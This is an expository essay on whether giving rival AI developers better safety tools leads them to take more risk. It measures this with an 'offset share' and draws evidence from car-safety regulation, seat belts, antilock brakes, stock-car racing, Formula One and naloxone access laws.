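# Risk compensation when rival AI developers receive better safety tools

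## The question and how to measure an answer

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Road-safety researchers have argued about it since the 1930s, when some suspected that drivers with better brakes would leave themselves less room to stop. Economists often call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car-safety rules. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) when a company or government finds a way to make AI systems safer and must decide whether to share it with a competitor. The competitor may become safer, or may use the added protection to move faster.

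A developer of large AI models might give a rival a method for catching dangerous behaviour in a model before release. As an illustration, the rival might currently have a 10% chance of a serious failure over the coming year, which the method would cut to 5% if the rival changed nothing else. The method is a safety tool, meaning any method, device or finding that lowers the chance of disaster if its user's behaviour stays the same.

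Real developers have begun to discuss roughly this kind of help. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working on safety with its main competitors, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a narrower plan, still under negotiation in September 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. A list of weaknesses found by a competitor also counts as a safety tool, because fixing them makes a developer safer at the same pace of development.

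The rival in the example might install the method and keep the same models and release dates, in which case its risk would fall to 5%. It might instead decide that it is now safe enough to train a more powerful model sooner, or to release one it had been holding back, which would be risk compensation. Or it might keep its release dates but cut its own safety staff because somebody else has done part of their job, which economists call crowding out. An outsider who sees only that the rival's risk has risen back to 8% can't tell which of these two responses caused it, but they call for different remedies. For example, the giver could ask the rival to maintain its safety budget, but that wouldn't stop the rival from developing models twice as fast on the same budget.

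The hopeful response has its own economic logic. People often buy more of something when its price falls, and a developer may likewise do more safety work when a week of a researcher's time removes more danger than it used to. A developer that once regarded 10% as the best it could manage may now aim for 4%, adding checks that weren't worth the trouble before. A rival can also use a tool for detecting danger, learn that its model is worse than it thought, and slow down. A large company could do several of these things at once, with the product side speeding up while the safety side raises its standards, and an observer would see only the net result.

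Capability spillover is different from risk compensation. It occurs when the safety tool itself makes an AI system more useful or powerful. The usual example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A rival that receives such a tool gets a stronger system even if its appetite for risk, its schedule and its safety budget don't change. A method for protecting model files against theft has hardly any spillover, but it could still prompt risk compensation in a developer that had been afraid to build a model it couldn't guard.

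Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of AI competition with the researcher Robert Trager, describes a scenario in which safety researchers make a breakthrough and explain it to every relevant company and government. Several years later, the AI systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. The group explains that the breakthrough made systems safer at any given level of performance, which let companies pursue more performance to beat their rivals. This can't happen to a company already at its performance limit, the level of capability or speed beyond which it would gain nothing even if safety were no concern. Modeling Cooperation also thinks that in most activities, such as cycling with a helmet, risk compensation reduces the safety benefit without eliminating it. The useful question is therefore how much of the benefit is lost.

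### The offset share

The offset share is the part of the expected safety gain that changed behaviour cancels:

$$\text{offset share} = 1 - \frac{\text{realised reduction in risk}}{\text{reduction at unchanged behaviour}}$$

In the example, the reduction at unchanged behaviour is 5 percentage points. If the rival's risk ends at 8%, the realised reduction is 2 points, so the offset share is $1 - 2/5$, or 60%. If it ends at 10%, the offset share is 100% and the tool has not reduced the risk at all. If it ends at 12%, the realised reduction is minus 2 points, the offset share is 140%, and the tool has backfired. The offset share can also be negative, if the rival responds to safety becoming easier by being more careful than the giver expected.

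| Rival's risk after the gift | Realised reduction (points) | Offset share | Evans's $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 | −20% | +0.2 |
| 5% | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| 8% | 2 | 60% | −0.6 |
| 10% | 0 | 100% | −1 |
| 12% | −2 | 140% | −1.4 |

The last column is an older version of the same measure. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a chapter of his book on traffic safety, compared what engineers expected from a change to cars or roads with what road users made of it. He wrote

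$$\Delta S_{\text{act}} = (1 + f)\,\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$$

where $\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$ is the fractional improvement in safety to expect if nobody behaves differently, $\Delta S_{\text{act}}$ is the improvement that actually occurs, and $f$ is a "feedback parameter". Dividing through by $\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$ shows that $1 + f$ is the realised gain over the expected one, so the offset share is simply $-f$. An experiment by Evans and Herman from 1976 shows the idea at its cleanest. Drivers judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with the car's full acceleration and sometimes with less. Full acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. In seconds of margin, that is an offset share of 74%.

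Evans placed road-safety measures in all five ranges of $f$, from safer than expected to harmful. For most of them he assigned only a range, because he thought the evidence was too uncertain to support a specific number. Estimates of the offset share for AI will probably be no more precise, since there are only a handful of developers to study rather than millions of drivers.

He also disliked the term "risk compensation" because it suggests a narrower range of responses than the data show and presupposes an explanation of the effect it names. Keeping two terms partly addresses his objection. The offset share is what an observer measures, and risk compensation is one possible cause of it.

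Energy researchers use the same measure. A household with a more efficient boiler may heat more rooms, which is an example of the "rebound effect". CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand, notes that studies usually report this effect as a percentage of the expected savings. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC, 2007) uses "backfire" for a rebound so large that total energy use rises, which is an offset share above 100%.

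UKERC treats changed behaviour as only one explanation for savings that fall short of engineering estimates, and the same caution applies to AI. The engineers may have been too optimistic. If the method in the example would have brought the rival's risk down only to 7% at unchanged behaviour, then a final figure of 8% means an offset share of 33%, and most of the shortfall comes from the method itself. AI developers also speed up for many reasons, so the rival's behaviour should be compared with what it would have done in the same year without the gift, rather than with what it did the year before.

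### What the rival believes, and how soon it reacts

People respond to the safety they believe they have. Evans knew of no case in which a safety change that road users couldn't see had measurably changed their behaviour. Few drivers know about the steel beams inside their car doors, so the beams protect them about as well as the engineers calculated. But drivers notice better brakes and grippier tyres every time they drive, and Evans was fairly confident that they would use part of the added safety to drive faster.

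An AI developer has to install a safety method it receives, so it can't be as unaware of it as the driver with reinforced doors, but it can misjudge how well the method works. Suppose the method cuts a rival's risk from 10% to 5%, but the rival believes the risk has fallen to 2%. The rival then speeds up until it estimates its risk at 5%, which it considers a large improvement. If the extra speed multiplies the risk by 2.5, the true risk is now 12.5%. The speed has added 7.5 percentage points after the method removed 5, so the offset share is 150%, even though the developer sincerely meant to halve its risk. A rival that doubts the method will change little and keep nearly all of the gain.

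Responses also take time. A driver gets used to new brakes within days, but a developer may have signed computing contracts and scheduled training runs many months ahead. If the rival's risk is 5% in the first year after the gift and 8% in the second, the offset share is 0% in the first year, 60% in the second, and about 30% over both. A study of the first year alone would therefore understate the eventual response.

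The safety gained before a rival adjusts still counts, and it could be a large part of the total if the dangerous period is short. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of the run-up to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, sets the length of that period at 18 months if development runs at full speed. A rival that needed a year to adjust would have only six months left to offset its extra safety by taking more risks.

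### Accidents per use and accidents in total

If a safety tool cuts an AI model's failure rate from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 2,000, and users respond by giving the model three times as many tasks, the total number of failures rises by half. The offset share is 0% when measured per task, because the failure rate fell exactly as expected, but 200% when measured in total failures. The total is the more important measure when a single failure could be catastrophic.

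Painted pedestrian crossings show how greater use and a higher accident rate can combine. Evans recounts a 1972 study by Herms, who compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Cars hit 177 pedestrians at the painted crossings and 31 at the others. The number hit per pedestrian was about twice as high at the painted crossings, so the nearly sixfold difference reflects roughly three times the use and twice the rate. Evans suspected that the paint made walkers feel safer even though drivers were no more careful. That seems plausible, but walkers chose where to cross, and those who chose the painted crossings may have been slower or frailer.

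In the April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a case in which the rate of misbehaviour fell but the danger rose. The company called the model its best-aligned to date, meaning that it kept closest to the behaviour its developers intended, but judged that it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. This was partly because the model was reliable enough that staff used it broadly, often with more powerful access and less frequent human interaction than they had allowed earlier models. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, whom clients hire for harder climbs.

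The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the analogy faulty for treating the risk as a matter of trust between an expert and a client. That objection doesn't affect the arithmetic of rate and use. The model was also far more capable than its predecessors, which raises the stakes of a failure regardless of its users' attitude. This is a harder problem for estimating an offset share from this case. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the net result at "very low, but higher than for previous models" and doesn't divide the increase between the two causes.

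### Terms for a contest between developers

The 10% in the example covers a whole year. Formal models usually work with the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the hazard rises with AI capability, and safety knowledge lowers it at every later level of capability. Total risk also depends on how long a developer spends at each level. A developer that slows down reaches each level with more safety knowledge but spends more months there, so delay doesn't automatically reduce the total risk.

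An externality is harm that an actor's choice causes to others and that the actor does not take into account. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, where a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. A firm that weighs only its own lost profits ignores the losses to the other firm and the public, so it may accept an offset share that everyone else would find alarming.

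An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Two developers can be in equilibrium when both are racing, or developing at full speed, even if both would prefer that both were pacing, or limiting capability to what safety methods can handle. This complicates the measurement, because a gift of safety tools that leads the rival to speed up may lead the giver to speed up too. The offset share reflects the effect on the world only if it is measured after both developers have settled on a speed and includes the giver's risk as well as the rival's.

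The offset share may also depend on whether the tool goes to the leader (the developer ahead in capability) or the laggard (the one behind). Fernández Domingos and Han, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), found that participants who were behind in a laboratory race chose the unsafe option more often than those ahead.

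## Safer cars on the road and on the racetrack

Unlike commuters, racing drivers earn their living by finishing ahead of one another. If rivalry leads people to use more of their added safety to go faster, the offset share should be larger on the racetrack than on the road. AI developers also compete with one another, so the comparison is relevant to what they might do with a safety tool from a competitor. Researchers have studied both kinds of driver, but they still disagree about the size of the offset on ordinary roads.

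### Peltzman's prediction and his critics

In the 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter from a free-market think tank in Canada, lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without this equipment, so it should have cut deaths by about a sixth. In a 1975 study, Peltzman examined whether it had reduced deaths by that much.

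In his theory, drivers weigh saving time against danger. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) explains that driving faster shortens a trip but raises the chance of an accident. Equipment that makes accidents less harmful lowers the expected harm from hurrying, so drivers hurry more and have more accidents, though each is milder. The theory doesn't determine how much more they hurry. Kip Viscusi, who used a similar model in 1984, thought total harm would increase only under conditions that are hard to meet, though it could happen if people misjudged the chance of an accident.

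Peltzman used the past relationship between death rates and economic and other conditions to predict how many people would have died without regulation, then compared the prediction with the actual number. He found that fewer car occupants died than predicted, but enough additional pedestrians and motorcyclists died to cancel the gain, which makes the offset share 100% across all road users.

The weak point is the prediction of how many people would have died without regulation. Suppose the rules cut annual deaths from 60,000 to 50,000, the one-sixth reduction that engineers expected. If the equation predicts only 50,000 deaths without the rules, the analyst sees no benefit and concludes that drivers have cancelled it out. A forecast that is 17% too low therefore looks the same as complete risk compensation. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and judged them too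 unstable to be useful for prediction. It also found that his conclusions about young drivers disagreed with their accident record.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had included motorcyclists in his figures for deaths outside cars. Motorcyclist deaths go up when more people ride motorcycles, even if car drivers are as careful as ever. Robertson changed the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, and removed stand-in measures that he thought distorted the results. The revised model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving.

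Robertson's later *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) used better data, covering 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. The federal standards were associated with substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. He estimated that there were about 37,000 fewer deaths in total. The decrease in fatal collisions with pedestrians and other road users suggests that drivers of the regulated cars did not become more reckless. But the standards covered brakes as well as belts, and better brakes protect pedestrians directly, so they could have masked some extra recklessness.

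Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it, which suggests an offset share well below 100%. In a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his original work "primitive" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says his critics accept it too and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases.

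### Seat belts

Seat belts allow a cleaner test because US states made them compulsory at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used yearly data on belt use and deaths for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can show more deaths where more people wear belts. Cohen and Einav think this is probably why some earlier studies supported Peltzman. To avoid this problem, they used only the changes in belt use that resulted from changes in the law.

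Cohen and Einav then looked separately at people outside cars. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so belts can affect pedestrian deaths only by changing how belted people drive. Greater belt use reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among anyone else. When they didn't account for who chooses to buckle up, they could reproduce some of the earlier findings of risk compensation, but the effect on people outside cars became statistically insignificant once they did.

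But belts also saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. If the official figure is right for drivers who don't change their behaviour, the offset share is between 46% and 73%. That is a large shortfall, given that there was no clear sign of careless driving.

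Part of the explanation may be that cautious people are more likely to obey the law. They have fewer serious crashes, so a belt on a cautious driver saves fewer lives than a belt on an average one. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans found that the number of lives actually saved roughly matched a forecast that allowed for this difference. He put the offset share for compulsory belts between −20% and 10%. He also cited a test-track study in which drivers didn't change their speed when they put belts on or took them off. Evans thought belts might even make people slightly more careful, because fastening one reminds them that they could crash.

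The newer evidence mostly agrees with Cohen and Einav. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced their results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Deaths outside the car did not rise in the main estimates, but they did in some alternative estimates, including several that gave more weight to populous states, so the evidence against risk compensation isn't quite conclusive.

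The strongest recent challenge concerns method. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that neither crash tests nor police reports can reveal the full effect of a safety device. Crash tests don't capture drivers' decisions, such as whether to go out in a snowstorm, and police reports include only the drivers who crashed. This counts against Evans, who studied belt effectiveness by comparing people within crashes, and against Traynor (1993), whose *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* found support for risk compensation in individual accident reports. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in studies of whole states, such as Cohen and Einav's.

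Their snowstorm example also shows a limit of the pedestrian test. If a driver feels safe enough in a belt to set out in snow, then slides into a ditch and dies, the death offsets some of the benefit of belts without adding to pedestrian deaths. Compensation of this sort could explain some of Cohen and Einav's shortfall. The offset share for belts is probably small, but the state data alone can't rule out a moderate one.

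### Antilock brakes and driver assistance

Better brakes give drivers more room to compensate than seat belts do, because they allow the same stopping distance at a higher speed. The best-known trial involved taxi drivers in Munich. According to Evans, Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm reported in 1987 that they had randomly assigned the drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. A separate German study had predicted that fitting every car with antilock brakes could reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

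The taxis with antilock brakes had about as many crashes overall as those without, but fewer of some kinds and more of others. Their drivers seemed to reduce their care on snow and ice by more than the brakes justified. The offset share was about 100% by number of crashes but lower by harm, because the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz describe a similar result from a 1997 study by Sagberg and colleagues, in which drivers with antilock brakes drove faster, followed other cars more closely, and had no fewer accidents per hour on the road.

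German insurers had found that cars with antilock brakes crashed more than similar cars without them, but riskier drivers might have been the ones buying the brakes. Random assignment rules out that explanation for the Munich results, because the taxi drivers didn't choose their brakes. But severe crashes are rare, so chance could easily hide an improvement of about 10% in a fleet of taxis. Taxi drivers also differ from most motorists, since they spend all day learning what their brakes can do and can earn more by saving time.

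Drivers do not always cancel out the benefit of better grip by driving faster. In a Swedish study from 1976, drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them but still kept a larger margin against skidding. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz report a worse result for training, from an experiment in which young people who received extensive driving lessons had significantly more crashes than those who received a minimal course or none. The group with extensive lessons also got their licences sooner, so some of the extra crashes may have come from driving more rather than driving worse.

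Evidence on newer devices is more encouraging. In a 2006 study, Maheshri, Winston and Fred Mannering found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. In a 2025 study, Maheshri, Winston and a third colleague found that even low levels of automated safety technology reduce accidents and deaths. Jensen, reporting for the news organisation FairWarning, cites Leon Robertson's finding that vehicles with electronic stability control, which helps prevent rollovers, had 42% fewer fatalities. Most drivers rarely notice stability control working, so they have little reason to respond to it. But the vehicles that had it may have differed in other ways, and calculating how much of the benefit was offset by riskier driving would require an estimate of how many deaths the device should have prevented.

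These studies don't support a single average, because their offset shares range from slightly below zero for seat belts to about 100% for antilock brakes, and Maheshri and Winston would discard many of the methods used to estimate them. *The effects of varying safety conditions on the external costs* gave a looser summary of the earlier literature, saying that most analyses found regulation made roads safer overall, but by less than engineers had predicted, and left pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk.

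### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the boldest claim in this debate. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that each driver has a target level of risk and keeps adjusting until the risk he perceives matches it. Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, gives the formula for a whole population:

$$A = R \times H \times N$$

$A$ is the total loss from accidents, $R$ the average target level of risk, $H$ the average number of hours of exposure and $N$ the number of people. Safety equipment doesn't appear in the formula. If a new device leaves $R$ unchanged, accident losses may fall for a while, but they return to their old level once drivers realise that the roads have become safer, so the long-run offset share is 100%. Only something that changes how much risk people want, such as a reward for driving without accidents,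 can reduce losses permanently.

Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand driving in 1967 is often cited as an example of risk compensation because it made the roads seem more dangerous. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, and that deaths returned to their earlier level within two years. This fits Wilde's account of drivers correcting a mistaken impression of the danger, but it also fits the milder idea that people are careful when they do something unfamiliar.

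Jackson tested the theory with 24 people in a driving simulator. Each drove four ten-minute sessions, with a high or low speed limit and a penalty of either 50 cents or two dollars for causing an accident. They had more accidents when the penalty was lower and about the same number under either speed limit, as Wilde would predict. The second result is weak support, because an experiment this small could miss a real difference. The first suggests that the penalty for a crash matters even when nobody is racing.

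The seat-belt laws provide a larger test, and the results count against the theory. If drivers gradually adjusted back to a fixed target level of risk, the benefit should have faded. Anderson and colleagues instead found that the stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by about 5% in their first year and by 8% to 9% after four years or more. A defender could reply that Wilde's formula covers all accident losses, including dented cars, and not only deaths. That reply makes the theory very hard to refute, because nobody can observe the target directly and no complete record of the losses exists.

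### Stock-car racing

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, looked for risk compensation in NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing league. Racing avoids many of the problems of road data because the league decides what safety equipment the cars carry, it mostly avoids racing in the rain, and its drivers are all highly skilled. Sobel told Insurance Journal that the sport let them watch "the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather conditions" as the cars changed (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007).

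The study covers the major safety advances from 1972 to 1993. *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) lists roll cages, five-point harnesses, window nets and stronger windscreens among the features of a modern race car. According to The New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, Sobel and Nesbit measured recklessness by the number of accidents and cautions (periods when officials slow the field after an incident). They found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. They also examined five drivers with long careers separately, to avoid being misled by people who had entered only a few races, and found that these drivers too had more accidents as their cars became safer.

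Total injuries still fell. If a 10% improvement means a 10% lower chance of injury in any given accident, and 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents, then injuries change by a factor of

$$0.90 \times 1.02 = 0.918$$

That is a fall of 8.2% instead of the expected 10%, so the offset share is about 18%. This conversion is rough because more reckless driving could also make each accident worse.

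Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' Is Racin'"*, studied a single device, the HANS head-and-neck restraint, which stops a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. According to Tedium (2021), the restraint had existed for nearly a decade before the driver Dale Earnhardt died at the Daytona 500 in 2001, and it took his death to make the sport act. Drivers had worried that the restraint would slow their escape from a burning car, according to Building Speed. The availability of a safety tool was therefore not enough to get these competitors to use it.

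After NASCAR made the restraint compulsory, accidents per race rose, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared. The restraint could at most have prevented all serious injuries, so the offset share for drivers must have been close to zero. Pope and Tollison found a greater risk to spectators and to the pit crews who service the cars during a race. The restraint did not protect them, so the extra accidents only increased their danger.

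Other things changed in the same years as the restraint. Earnhardt's death drew attention to safety throughout the sport, and in 2007 NASCAR was introducing the Car of Tomorrow, a new design with further protection. Jayski's *Study* (2007) reports the NASCAR researchers' prediction that crashes would settle at a higher rate once drivers had learned to handle the new car. Because the changes came so close together, it is hard to say how many of the extra crashes to attribute to any one of them.

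Some people in the sport thought drivers were forgetting the danger. Econlib quotes Geoff Smith, the president of Roush Racing, complaining of an "undeserved complacency" after five years with no deaths in NASCAR's top three series. By 2015, Building Speed counted only eight full-time drivers in the premier series who had raced when drivers still died. If caution depends on remembering the danger, the offset could keep growing for years after a safety measure arrives, as the people who remember why it was needed retire.

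The figure for Formula One is much less reassuring. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) found that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset share of about 100%. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying in an accident. As with Peltzman's estimate, anything else that made racing deadlier in that decade could be miscounted as recklessness unless the analysis fully accounted for it.

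### Whether rivalry enlarges the offset

| Safety change | Drivers | Offset share | Outcome counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car standards, Peltzman's estimate | Motorists | 100% | All road deaths |
| Seat belts, Evans's estimate | Motorists | −20% to 10% | Occupant deaths |
| Seat belts, Cohen and Einav against the official forecast | Motorists | 46% to 73%, if behaviour explains the whole shortfall | Lives saved |
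| Antilock brakes in Munich | Taxi drivers | About 100% | Number of crashes |
| NASCAR safety advances, 1972–1993 | Racing drivers | About 18% | Driver injuries |
| Head-and-neck restraint in NASCAR | Racing drivers | Close to 0% | Serious driver injuries |
| Formula One changes, 1963–1973 | Racing drivers | About 100% | Driver casualties |

The offset estimates for racing and for road driving both range from about zero to about 100%, and the two NASCAR figures are lower than most of the road estimates. If rivalry were the main influence, the racing figures should be clearly higher. But the comparison doesn't show that rivalry has no effect, because racing differs from commuting in several other ways, some of which lower the offset.

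Racing drivers may have less room to respond to safer cars. A former amateur racer, commenting on a report by Claims Journal (2007), insisted that good drivers already drive at the limit of their vehicles and never think about a new roll bar when choosing how fast to take a corner. One angry reader's comment is weak evidence, but a driver already near his performance limit can't go much faster in response to extra protection.

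The same reader pointed out that a driver who wrecks can't win. A neck restraint makes a crash less painful but doesn't change that, so drivers still have most of their reason to avoid crashing. On the racetrack, then, rivalry encourages caution. On the road, a driver who bumps another car at low speed loses some money and an afternoon.

However, a little extra speed is worth more to a racing driver, who may gain a place by being a fraction of a second faster, than to a commuter, who gets home a minute earlier. This should make racing drivers more willing to trade added safety for speed, and it is the part of racing that most resembles a contest between AI developers. Munich's taxi drivers weren't racing anyone, but time was worth money to them, and they seem to have offset far more of their added protection than NASCAR drivers did. That suggests the reward for speed can matter a good deal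 even without a direct opponent.

Racing drivers are also a self-selected group. People who greatly fear injury choose other careers, and those who remain may give injury so little weight that making it less likely hardly changes their decisions. Selection could also make safer cars change drivers' decisions more, if the sport attracts people who enjoy using all the safety margin they have. The NASCAR studies can't distinguish between these possibilities because they include no similar drivers who weren't competing.

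The type of device may matter as much as the driver. Belts and neck restraints reduce the harm from a crash, and riskier driving usually offsets only a modest share of the benefit to the people wearing them. Better brakes make a crash less likely at a given speed, so drivers can use them to go faster or follow more closely, as drivers in Munich apparently did. There are exceptions to this pattern, such as the early airbags in Maheshri and Winston's 2006 study. Still, anyone comparing belts on the road with restraints on the track, or brakes with restraints, can easily mistake a difference between devices for a difference between drivers.

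A better test would keep the driver and the device the same and change only the reward for winning. NASCAR came close to this when it changed its championship format. Building Speed suggests that the Chase, a later championship format, encouraged riskier driving than the one in force during Sobel and Nesbit's study. Researchers could test whether drivers responded more to each safety improvement after the change, although the cars were changing too.

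The racing figures are also a limited guide to AI because they count harm to drivers, who have strong reasons to protect themselves. The league has weaker reasons to protect them, and Sobel and Nesbit noted that more accidents with fewer injuries might even attract fans. If an AI developer causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will be outside the company. They will be more like the pit crews and spectators, who faced more danger after the restraint was introduced, even though it worked almost perfectly for the drivers wearing it.

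## Overdose antidotes and HIV prevention drugs

Safer cars mostly change how people drive, since nearly everyone would be driving anyway. A medical tool can also change how many people take a risk at all, most obviously by keeping some of them alive. Naloxone and pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) both came into wide use while people publicly debated whether they would encourage risky behavior. Naloxone, given by injection or nasal spray, reverses an overdose of heroin or another opioid if somebody administers it in time. PrEP is medicine that people take to avoid catching HIV.

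### The naloxone laws

In the United States, naloxone long required a doctor's prescription, and many people worried about being sued or prosecuted for prescribing or giving it. States removed these obstacles at different times. Some allowed prescriptions for a friend or relative of the person at risk, and some issued standing orders that let anyone buy naloxone at a pharmacy. By 2017, every state had some kind of naloxone access law.

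The staggered dates created a natural experiment. If opioid deaths rise by 10% in a state that has just passed a law and by 15% in states that haven't, the law seems to have reduced the increase by 5 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the law, deaths would have followed the same trend in all of these states.

*The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) examined naloxone access laws in American cities from 2010 to 2015. After the laws took effect, opioid-related emergency room visits rose by 15%, arrests for possessing opioids by 17%, and opioid-related thefts by 30%, though from a base of only about two per million residents a month on average. Deaths did not change overall, but they rose by 14% in the Midwest, which would mean that naloxone access had backfired there. The published version, *The Effects of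 Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), again reported more emergency visits and thefts, with no measurable net reduction in deaths.

If emergency visits track overdoses, 15% more overdoses with the same number of deaths means that the average overdose became about 13% less deadly. The increase in overdoses would then have cancelled the whole gain, for an offset share of 100%. But overdoses can increase without anyone becoming more reckless. In a town with 100 overdoses a year, ten of them fatal, naloxone might save five people. If each of those five overdoses once more the next year, the town will record 105 overdoses. Doleac and Mukherjee say that riskier use and the survival of people who go on using could both raise the number of overdoses, and that their estimates can't separate the two.

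*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) was much more hopeful. It used death records for 1999 to 2014 and found that naloxone laws were associated with a 9% to 10% reduction in opioid-related deaths. The 2017 working-paper version also found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

### Why similar data gave opposite answers

The two teams were largely studying different states. The reduction that Rees and colleagues found seems to come from states that passed laws before 2011, while most states passed theirs in 2014 or later. The drug market had also changed since the early laws of the 2000s, because by 2014 fentanyl, a far more potent opioid, was spreading.

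Fentanyl makes the Midwestern result especially hard to interpret. Doleac and Mukherjee found that fentanyl-related deaths there rose by 84% after the laws, and suggested that naloxone may have encouraged people to use the stronger drug. But if fentanyl reached Midwestern cities at about the time their states passed the laws, deaths would have risen even if no one had become less cautious. Doleac and Mukherjee allowed for a steady trend in each state, which wouldn't capture a sudden change in the drug supply. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found increases in deaths from synthetic opioids, heroin and cocaine after states passed naloxone laws and laws restricting prescription opioids. Naloxone doesn't reverse the effects of cocaine, so the increase in cocaine deaths is a hint that something besides the antidote was changing.

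Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a naloxone law. Doleac and Mukherjee dated each state's law from its first third-party prescriptions or standing orders. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Rees and his co-authors reported 13% fewer deaths where the law removed criminal liability for possessing naloxone, and almost no effect where it didn't. A state can therefore count as having a law in one study and be in the comparison group for the same year in another.

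Naloxone also takes time to reach people's homes after a law passes. Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, made this objection in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), and Doleac and Mukherjee's figures for her city support her. Baltimore's programme gave out about 508 kits a year from 2010 to 2014, 2,515 in 2015 and 9,339 in 2016. Maryland's law took effect in October 2015 and the study's data end that December, so they miss most of the expansion. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, a programme was already distributing naloxone in 2005, nine years before the state law, according to *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* (Dasgupta, Bell and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the programme's records.

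Slow distribution could explain why deaths didn't fall at first, but it can't easily explain the 15% rise in emergency visits, since people are unlikely to take more risks because of an antidote they don't have. They might have overestimated how easily they could get it, but the only evidence of greater awareness was a 7% rise in Google searches for naloxone.

The statistical method can also go wrong when every state eventually adopts a law. Suppose state A's law cuts deaths by five in its first year and by another five in its second. State B adopts the same law a year later and also has five fewer deaths in its first year. Deaths fell by five in both states that year, so if the analysis uses A as the comparison for B, B's law appears to have done nothing. Kung, Martin and Lok (2026), in *Regression Not-to-the-Mean*, showed how serious this can be, using overdose deaths and the dates when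 media in each state first reported that someone had been prosecuted for supplying a fatal dose. A model that assumed a constant effect estimated a 6% higher risk of death after the first report, but the same kind of model estimated an average reduction of 26% when they let the effect vary with time. They weren't studying naloxone laws, but states also adopted those laws at different times.

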